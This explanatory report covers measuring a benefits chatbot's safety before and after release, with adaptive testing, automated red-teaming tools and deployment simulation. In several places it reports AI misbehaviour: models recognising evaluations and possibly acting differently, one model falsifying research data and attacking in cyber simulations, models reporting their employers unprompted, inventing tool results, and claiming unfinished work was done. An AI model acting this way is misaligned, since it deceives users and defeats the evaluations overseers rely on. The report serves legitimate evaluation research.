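Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. A customer could avoid every change in the table by using the March version until OpenAI withdrew it. This practice, called pinning, is the best objection to the claim that systems change after release. If the agency pins its model, it removes one large source of change and can schedule its next test for the day it moves to a new version.

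Pinning a model version works only for as long as the supplier keeps that version running. In 2023 OpenAI kept each version for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, so the agency should ask how long its supplier will keep one. A pinned model also misses improvements. A customer who stayed with GPT-4's March version would have kept a model that answered 78% of the jailbroken questions, when the newer version answered 31%.

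Most importantly, pinning keeps only the model the same. The agency's staff will keep editing its guidance, claimants will ask about whatever is in the news, and attackers will find new methods. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and consulted about 200 outside experts, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They concluded that controlled tests before release can't account for these changes in real use. Their conclusion is a summary of expert opinion and doesn't show how large the changes are.

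### Changes while one model is in service

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) reports how often ChatGPT misbehaved in real conversations under a series of GPT-5 models. An AI grader labelled the replies, and the researchers tracked the rate of each kind of misbehaviour week by week.

The median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger while a single OpenAI model was in service than when OpenAI replaced one model with the next. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, an operator who re-tested only when a new model arrived would therefore have missed the larger change. Above the 75th percentile the order reversed, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

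Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation doesn't come from users alone. Weekly counts of rare misbehaviour are also small, so they vary by chance. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually little data, but that probably didn't remove all the noise.

The updates to the system prompt make it hard to tell why the rates changed. The case for measuring after release is just as strong, because an operator who edits the instructions after a test is no longer running the system that passed.

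### When a change exceeds the margin

The chatbot's error rate can rise even if the chatbot doesn't change. In the earlier example, 1 question in 500 described shared custody and the chatbot got 80% of those wrong, so it made 80 such mistakes a month. Suppose the agency had decided it could tolerate 150. The government then announces a new rule on shared custody, and the share of questions about it rises to 1 in 100. With 50,000 questions a month, the chatbot now makes 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 400 of these mistakes. A nightly run of 500 fixed questions would give the same score as before.

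A new model can have the same effect. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 misstated what a tool had returned, or invented a result, in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and that GPT-5.4 did so in about 207. If the same happened with the benefits chatbot, its monthly total of such replies would rise from about 33 to 103. It might not, since ChatGPT's users ask about very different things.

Other rates hardly changed. This table shows the number of bad replies per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured in real ChatGPT use for four successive models.

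| Kind of reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

An organisation that cared only about self-harm could have changed models twice and seen almost no change in the rate. Whether a change matters also depends on how much margin for error the original decision left. At the costs assumed earlier, if the chatbot gave wrong office hours twice as often, it would cost claimants another £2,500 a month, which the agency could probably accept. Twice as many wrongful refusals, in which the chatbot tells eligible families that they don't qualify, would cost them another £30,000 a month. So the agency can reasonably check office hours once a quarter and wrongful refusals every week.

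### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Staff can predict the effects of some changes, so the claim that nobody can know which changes matter is too strong. The agency does not need to repeat a red-team exercise after changing the colour of its website. A new rule on shared custody will bring more questions about shared custody, and staff can prepare for them.

It is also surprisingly hard to forecast a new model's rates of misbehaviour more accurately than by assuming they will stay the same. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a forecast that repeated the old rates did about as well overall as the one Williams and colleagues made by running the new model on recent conversations. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 9 had rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

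The other 11 changed by more than that, and assuming no change gives no way to identify them. Past changes don't help much either. The rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. In 2023, the GPT-4 update that shortened its answers on prime numbers also raised its score from 1.2% to 37.8% on a task that required searching several Wikipedia articles. Few people would have predicted both effects from a description of the update.

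Assuming that a rate will stay the same requires knowing the earlier rate, and the earlier rates in OpenAI's comparison came from real conversations. An agency that has never measured its chatbot in use can only project from its pilot results. It is more defensible to claim that an operator can often guess which changes deserve attention but can't safely assume that the rest are harmless. This still supports later measurement, focused mostly on changes that look dangerous and errors that do serious harm.

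### Too few cases

A test can also mislead on the day of release, before anything has changed. It may contain too few cases or the wrong sort, or the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Better testing before release can reduce these problems, but it cannot measure what claimants will ask next year.

The agency's pilot of 1,000 questions produced no wrongful refusals and so left room for a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The same reasoning gives a rule for any sample size. If a misbehaviour has prevalence p, the chance that n independent replies all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

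(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The table applies the rule to a chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a month.

| Replies checked, with no failures | Highest plausible rate (3/n) | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 508 | 0.59% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
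| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.5 |

These are upper bounds and not estimates. The true rate may be zero, but a clean sample can't establish that.

The row for 508 matches the number of dialogues that annotators labelled in ARIA 0.1. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the chance that 508 random replies contain no example is (1 − 0.000352)^508, or about 84%, yet a chatbot with 50,000 replies a month would produce about 18 examples. Testers would need to check about 8,500 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

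Dialogues usually contain several replies, which gives testers more chances to see a failure. If each of the 508 dialogues had four replies, and failures were independent, the chance of missing the problem would fall to 49%. But failures in the same dialogue are rarely independent, because a person who describes an unusual household will probably get the same mistake several times.

GOV.UK Chat's app trial collected 2,670 questions from 641 people. If a certain error had never appeared, the rule would give an upper bound on its rate of 0.11% with every question counted as independent, or 0.47% if each person's questions succeeded or failed together. The appropriate bound is somewhere in between. Graders also make mistakes, and if they miss one failure in five, the bound rises by a quarter.

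### Unrepresentative cases

A larger pilot doesn't help if it leaves out some of the people who will use the system. Suppose the agency recruits its pilot users through an English-language newsletter, and the chatbot wrongly refuses 0.1% of their questions. After release, one question in ten arrives in another language, and the chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of those. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. At 50,000 questions a month, that means 145 wrongful refusals when the agency expected 50. A pilot with a million questions from newsletter readers would still have produced an estimate near 0.1%, and its narrower margin of error would have made that estimate look more reliable.

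Testers can also overestimate risk by choosing hard cases. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations that caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 produced harassing content on 29.4% of the relevant prompts but in 0.07% of replies in ordinary use, a more than 400-fold difference. The first figure, like a red team's success rate, doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

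Even a hard test doesn't always show which of two models is worse. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing more than doubled, while the rate in real use fell by 44%. An agency that chose between them using the hard prompts would have picked GPT-5, which did worse in real use.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a large, sensibly chosen sample can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses its title phrase for the difference between a model's behaviour on a task it recognises as a test and its behaviour on the same task in what looks like ordinary use. If a model lied in 0.1% of recognised tests and 0.4% of apparently ordinary conversations, the difference would be 0.3 percentage points.

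Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

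Those figures probably overstate how often models would recognise a test unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has been able to check.

Some tests are far easier to recognise than others. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. For every type of traditional evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved homework or people trying out what the model could do.

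Researchers can also measure awareness by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found statements about being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% with Astra's reasoning at its maximum. *The Evaluation Differential* reports roughly 9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one test, but the tests differed, so the models can't be ranked on these numbers.

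A model may also detect that it is being tested without saying so in writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal signals of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Counting how often models write that they are being tested therefore gives a minimum for how often they detect it.

None of these measurements shows how much behaviour changes as a result. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to awareness. But the size of the effect is unknown for most systems, and its direction can vary. A model might follow the rules more carefully in a test and so look safer than it is, or it might take more risks because nothing appears to be real. AISI found that Astra's reasoning in the cybersecurity simulations often mentioned that the environment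 might be fake. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes this, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger in real use. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

Collecting more cases doesn't solve this problem. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, it falsified none in another 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the highest plausible rate for that second set is 0.015%. Apollo still doesn't consider such low rates substantial evidence of how the model will behave, because awareness of being tested was so common and testing lasted only three days.

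At the benefits agency, evaluation awareness probably has little effect on answers about office hours, which depend mostly on whether the search tool finds the right page. It matters more for behaviour that could plausibly differ under observation, such as whether the chatbot admits that it found no relevant guidance. To assess that behaviour, the agency should give more weight to the pilot's real conversations than to any test it has written itself. It should also rewrite its fixed questions the way claimants type them, including spelling mistakes.

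## Tests that choose the next question from earlier answers

Fixed tests waste effort on questions that every chatbot gets right, since these don't help separate good chatbots from bad ones. The term "adaptive testing" covers two quite different methods that avoid this waste. *Adaptive measurement* estimates a model's overall performance from as few questions as possible. *Failure search* looks for things that a system gets wrong. The benefits agency could use adaptive measurement to rank the models it might rent, and failure search to find the kinds of household that its chatbot miscounts.

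### Choosing the most informative question

Adaptive measurement comes from examinations for people, including licensing exams for nurses and doctors. It relies on item response theory, a statistical model of how the chance of a right answer depends on both the test-taker and the question. In the common two-parameter version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that the test-taker answers correctly or, in a safety test, safely.
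- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, on a scale that usually has 0 as its midpoint.
- b is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50%.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b.

How much one answer adds to the estimate of θ is the question's information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose the agency's current estimate for a model is θ = 0, and two questions remain, both with a = 1. One has b = 0, so P is 0.5 and the question provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. The other has b = 3, so P is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047, and the question provides 0.045 units. The model will almost certainly get the harder question wrong, so its answer will hardly change the estimate.

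Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires about 11.1 units of information, which takes 45 questions like the easier one or 246 like the harder one. Discrimination matters even more, because information grows with its square. With a = 2 and b = 0, each question provides one unit, so 12 questions are enough.

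A program that runs such a test starts with an estimate of 0 for θ and asks the most informative question. After each answer, it re-estimates θ from all the answers so far and asks the most informative question left, until the standard error is small enough. Before the test can run, someone has to estimate a and b for every question from the answers of many earlier test-takers, a step called calibration.

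The best questions for one model may be useless for another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tracked a model through its training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start of training, and very difficult ones were the most informative by the end. The agency may therefore learn little about this year's models from a short fixed test chosen for last year's.

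### How many questions it saves

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried the method on 38 models. Their bank held 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions, with difficulties estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students in China. Each model answered the whole bank and also took an adaptive test. The adaptive test averaged 37 questions and took about eight minutes, compared with almost seven hours for the whole bank. The two ability estimates correlated at 0.988, with a root-mean-square error of 0.150 on a scale where the models ranged from −0.79 to 2.25.

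Most of the saving came from asking fewer questions, not from choosing them well. In a simulation with a set target for precision, random selection needed 89 questions, 97% fewer than the full bank, and adaptive selection needed 58, about a third fewer than random selection. For the real models, the researchers averaged 100 random tests of the same length as each model's adaptive test. Even those averages had a typical error of 0.174, against 0.150 for one adaptive test, so a single random test would probably do worse.

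Choosing questions adaptively helped most with the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 ranked first on the full question bank, but third when Zheng and colleagues chose questions at random, because too few of those were hard. Even the adaptive test needed 73 questions for o1, probably because the bank's hardest question had a difficulty of only 1.44.

They also report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. An organisation shouldn't count on the same result, because several models were within 0.05 of each other on the full bank, while the adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3.

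Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, got similar savings on general benchmarks. Their program needed 41 of 5,600 HellaSwag questions to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 to 3. To avoid overusing one type of question, it picked each question at random from the five most informative. The drawback is calibration, which used the answers of more than 3,000 models.

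Safety tests are a harder case because most models give safe answers to most questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on some of the models and then ranked ten others. The table compares each ranking with the one from the full benchmark. A value of 1 means the order was identical.

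| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions asked | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Needing only six of 5,694 questions is remarkable, but random selection did about as well on that benchmark by about 50 questions. On HarmBench random selection did slightly better, and on SafetyBench it did much better. For an agency with three candidate models, asking a few hundred random questions is simpler and costs little more. Spagliardi and colleagues say that calibration may not be worth the trouble for a test that will be run only once. It makes more sense for a laboratory or public institute that tests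 new models every month, especially if people have to grade the answers.

### What an ability score leaves out

The two-parameter model assumes that one number describes an AI model's performance. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not fit this assumption, because a model can refuse openly harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. Competence is uneven too, according to Zheng and colleagues, because models sometimes answer complex medical questions correctly but miss basic knowledge that matters for safety.

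Adaptive selection makes such gaps easy to overlook. The information formula includes a question's difficulty and discrimination but not the harm that a wrong answer would do. Once a model has an estimated ability of 2, a simple question about whether a pregnant claimant can apply carries little information, so the program will probably never select it. Calibration may already have removed the question, since Li, Tang and colleagues discard any that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time. This is sensible for ranking models, but if one model in 50 gets the pregnancy question wrong, the agency needs to know whether it has rented that model.

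So the agency should ask every candidate a fixed set of questions about its most serious errors, regardless of the questions' statistical value. It can then save effort on the remaining questions.

### Searching for failures

Failure search drops the aim of a fair overall score and spends its effort where the system seems weak. People do this when they red-team. An automated version has four parts:

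1. A *generator*, usually a language model, writes a test question or plays the user in a conversation.
2. The *target*, which is the system under test, answers.
3. A *grader* labels the answer against written criteria.
4. A *store* keeps the question, the answer, the label and the exact version of the target.

The generator then receives the stored results and writes the next question. Suppose the agency's generator writes ten questions on each of ten topics, and the grader finds three failures, all about who counts as a member of the household. The generator might write its next 100 questions on that topic, covering cases such as grandparents, lodgers and children who spend weekends elsewhere. If the chatbot fails 30 of those, the engineers have 33 examples to study and can probably work out which rule it applies wrongly.

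A loop like this can stop too early or push too hard. *Petri* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both problems in an open-source auditing tool. Early versions of the generator asked leading questions and set up obviously artificial scenarios. Some dropped a promising line of questioning after one refusal, while others kept pressing the target until it produced behaviour that matters only if it arises without pressure. The developers reduced these faults by reading transcripts and rewriting the generator's instructions, but some remained.

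Petri starts from short descriptions of a situation, called seed instructions. An auditor model turns each one into a long conversation with the model being tested, simulating both the user and any tools that model tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and take a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

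In its first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and used five models as auditors, which produced 555 conversations for each tested model. The same five models judged every conversation, producing 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. Some of the tested models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing when they had tools that let them act alone. Follow-up tests found that they sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

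### How well the graders did

*Bloom*, a companion tool, measures a single behaviour that the researcher specifies. One model writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, another conducts the conversations, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A conversation that scores 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom* to compare 16 models on four behaviours, and say the four evaluations took only a few days to devise and generate.

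To check that the scores were meaningful, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour as strong as the kind planted here, though subtle or very rare behaviour is harder to detect.

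Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how often a judge's scores are correct. A judge that put every transcript in the right order but scored each two points too low would have a perfect correlation of 1, yet it would miss every failure that deserved a 7 or an 8. The Bloom researchers found that Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed best on very low and very high scores. Before relying on a threshold, the agency should count how many failures its own grader misses and how many transcripts it wrongly flags as failures.

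Scores also depend on the generator, the model that conducts the conversation. One of the planted behaviours was a habit of growing steadily more peppy. With the same scenarios and judge, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the generator and by about 6 with the other generators. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the generator was bad at bringing out the behaviour, and running a second generator is the easiest way to find out which.

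### Turning discoveries into a regression suite

A failure is most useful if it stays in the test set after developers fix it. In programming, a *regression* is a fault that appears in something that used to work. A *regression suite* is a set of tests, many taken from past failures, that developers run on every new version.

For the household errors, the agency would go through these steps.

1. A caseworker confirms that the answer is wrong and writes down the right one.
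2. An engineer repeats the question to find out how often it fails, and records the version of the model, instructions and documents.
3. The engineer makes a repair and runs the question again, along with new variations that the engineer didn't use while making it.
4. The agency runs its ordinary questions too, in case the chatbot now refuses to discuss households at all.
5. The question and its variations join the suite.

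Majumdar and colleagues emphasize checking that a repair hasn't caused new problems, and argue that red-teaming is only for show if nobody tracks and fixes what it finds.

Repeating a test after a repair matters because answers vary. If a system fails a question 30% of the time and the repair does nothing, it will still pass a single check 70% of the time, but its chance of passing ten independent checks is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, say that an attack success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest running the exercise several times. They also recommend repeating it whenever the application's structure changes.

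Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Each version gets the same kind of test, but the conversations differ because Petri's auditor reacts to the model's replies. Bloom has a mode that sends exactly the same prompts each time. An organisation needs identical prompts to confirm that an old fault hasn't returned, and fresh conversations to find new faults.

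A regression suite needs maintenance. When income limits change in April, the correct answers to some of its questions change, and a chatbot that follows the new rules will fail those questions until someone updates the answers. A suite also gets easier to pass as engineers fix the failures it tests for, so after a year a perfect score mainly shows that the agency hasn't repeated its old mistakes.

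### Why the failure rate isn't the prevalence

In the household example, the search found 33 failures in 200 questions, or 16.5%. The generator put more than half its questions into the worst topic because it was the worst, so this rate doesn't estimate how often real questions would get bad answers. The agency would therefore be wrong to apply it to 50,000 real questions and expect 8,250 bad answers a month.

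The agency can correct for topic choice if it knows how often real claimants ask about each topic. For example, 2% of real questions might concern household membership.

| Topic | Test questions | Failures | Share of test | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household membership | 110 | 33 | 55% | 2% |
| The other nine topics | 90 | 0 | 45% | 98% |

Each failure gets a weight equal to its topic's share of real questions divided by that topic's share of test questions, which here is 0.02/0.55, or about 0.036. The estimated prevalence is 33 × 0.036/200 = 0.6%, or 300 bad answers a month.

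That is far more believable than 8,250, but it still rests on the doubtful assumptions that the generator's questions within the topic are typical of what claimants ask and that they cover everything claimants ask. Awkward households were overrepresented in the generated questions, whereas most claimants live in ordinary ones, so the true figure may be much lower. To correct for this, the agency would need to know how likely each question is in real use and in the test, and nobody knows either for a question that a language model has made up. Reweighting also can't account for questions that claimants ask but the generator would never write, because there are no test results for them to reweight.

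The agency learned a lot about household membership from the search, but very little about the other nine topics. The search found no failures in those topics, but only 90 questions covered them, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate could be as high as 3.3%. At 49,000 real questions a month, that would be more than 1,600 failures.

The rule for ending a conversation can also distort the rate. Bloom continues each conversation until the behaviour appears or it reaches the turn limit. If a target had a 5% chance of misbehaving at each turn, its chance of doing so within five turns would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. That is a reasonable measure of how the target holds up under persistence, but it overstates the risk for most claimants, who ask only one question.

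Generated conversations also tend not to look real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored Petri's audits of coding assistants on how hard they were to tell from real use. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code to work with, but the rate at which the target cheated on its tasks didn't change significantly. So unrealistic audits don't always produce different results from more realistic ones, although the study covers only cheating.

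For these reasons, Anthropic says that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and recommends comparing models with each other. An organisation that wants to know how common a behaviour is has to start from representative traffic.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some misbehaviour is so rare that a test of reasonable size won't contain an example. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict it from near misses. A question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if asked 1,000 times. They call the share of harmful answers the question's *elicitation probability*, which can be measured even if the first answer was safe.

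In their data, the highest elicitation probability p among n questions rose as n grew, with −ln(p) falling by roughly the same factor each time n grew tenfold. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extrapolated it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the agency asks the model 1,000 questions, many times each. It finds that the model fails 1% of the time on the worst question in a typical 100 and 4.6% of the time on the worst of all 1,000.

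| Number of questions | −ln(p) for the worst one | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.0% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |

The value of −ln(p) fell by a third between the first two rows, so the forecast reduces it by another third for each later row. The agency would receive 100,000 questions in about two months of real use, and it should expect the riskiest of them to have about a one in four chance of producing a harmful answer.

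Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a model write 100,000 such requests for each of 19 substances, then made forecasts using only a small sample of them. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the results.

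A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to tell a remote danger from a likely one, but it is much too imprecise for the agency's decision about wrongful refusals, because a forecast of 50 a month could mean anything from 5 to 500.

The forecast also describes the worst question and not the average one. To get the chance of at least one harmful answer in n questions, the researchers combine all the elicitation probabilities:

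1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if the chance for each question is small. With 50,000 questions that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance, it is about 63%.

All of these forecasts assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source. That was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from one generated pool. In real use, claimants' questions change with the rules, and attackers adapt theirs to the system. The largest simulated deployments were also no more than a thousand times the size of the test, so nobody has checked the method at the scale of billions of requests. The method is a promising way to learn more from a test that found no failures, provided that the test was a fair sample, which the results of a failure search would not be.

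### Objections to automated searches

A search that keeps whatever the grader marks as a failure will collect the grader's mistakes along with real faults. If engineers then adjust the chatbot until the grader stops flagging failures, they may have changed only the wording that triggered the flags. Petri's developers saw their grading models occasionally mark a transcript as misaligned when the written criteria ruled that out. Some of the grading models also seemed slightly biased towards models from their own family.

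A person can easily check the failures a search reports by reading them. Failures the grader missed are harder to find because they are among thousands of transcripts marked as fine. The agency could have a caseworker read a random 50 of those transcripts each month, and use a different grader for the final check than for the search. Anthropic's use of five judges also helps, though models trained on similar text may miss the same failures.

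A more serious objection is that an automated search will miss any harm that nobody thought to describe. Anthropic largely concedes this, having found that current models weren't very good at inventing high-level strategies and that Petri worked best with specific instructions from a person. Petri's general scales for anything that looks concerning can catch surprises within a scenario, but a search that begins with eligibility questions won't reveal that claimants have started using the chatbot for legal advice about eviction.

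The case for human red-teamers is strong here. Majumdar and colleagues think much of what now passes for AI red-teaming could be automated, but they want human red-teamers to ask those involved what the system must never be allowed to do. At the agency, caseworkers, claimants and lawyers would answer that question differently, and each answer could become a seed instruction from which a program produces 500 variations.

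The Petri software is free, and according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, an independent nonprofit now develops it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 ready-made scenarios, so a small organisation doesn't have to start from scratch. Computing can also be cheap. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an adaptive test could replace a $1,475 run of a large medical benchmark for less than $5. Repeated sampling costs far more, because asking 1,000 questions 500 times each requires 500,000 answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading probabilities directly from the model, but customers who rent a model often can't do that.

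For a small deployer, the larger expense is usually staff time. If the agency's search produces 40 apparent failures a month and a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each, checking takes nearly seven hours a month, not counting repairs. An agency that can't spare those hours should limit the search to errors that would make a family lose its benefits, and leave general faults in the model to the supplier.

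## Simulating a release from recent real conversations

Once people are using a chatbot, its operator can test a new model before release by giving it real questions from the past month and counting the bad answers. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on a series of ChatGPT models. Each kind of question comes up in the simulation about as often as in recent use, so the share of bad answers directly forecasts how common they will be after release, which a search for failures can't do.

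### The five steps

1. Researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model. They cut each one off just after a message from the user and discard the old model's reply, along with everything that followed it.
2. The new model, called the candidate, writes the next reply in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
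4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list and freeze the grader's instructions for every item on it. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare those rates with the forecasts.

Suppose someone planning a holiday asked GPT-5 to suggest a hotel, and then asked what seven nights at $143 would cost with 12% tax. GPT-5 answered $1,121.12, and the conversation moved on to restaurants. The simulation keeps everything through the question about cost, deletes the rest, and has GPT-5.1 reply instead.

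GPT-5.1 types the sum into its web browser tool and tells the user that it has searched for the total. The total is right, but the user now thinks it came from a website. The audit identifies this as a new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers define it. If the grader then finds 200 examples in 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 100 per 100,000. If the real rate after release is 120 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.2.

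### The test on ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their grader, a version of GPT-5, checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine involved misleading or otherwise unwanted conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

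The simulation was compared with two simpler forecasts. The "no change" forecast repeats the previous model's measured rates. The other uses OpenAI's set of difficult prompts and covers only nine of the 20 categories.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This kept the team from fitting its forecasts to the outcome, but anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts. The paper calls the forecasts pre-registered without making this distinction.

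### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The simulation was right 84% of the time when Williams and colleagues also included the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover.

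Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 of 10 directions correct against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. The lead also shrinks when smaller changes are included, to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall but misjudge by how much. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies in simulation and from 32.0 to 70.4 in real use. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected harassment to rise, but not to more than double.

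### Forecasting the rate

These are some of the final forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
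| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and calling it a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

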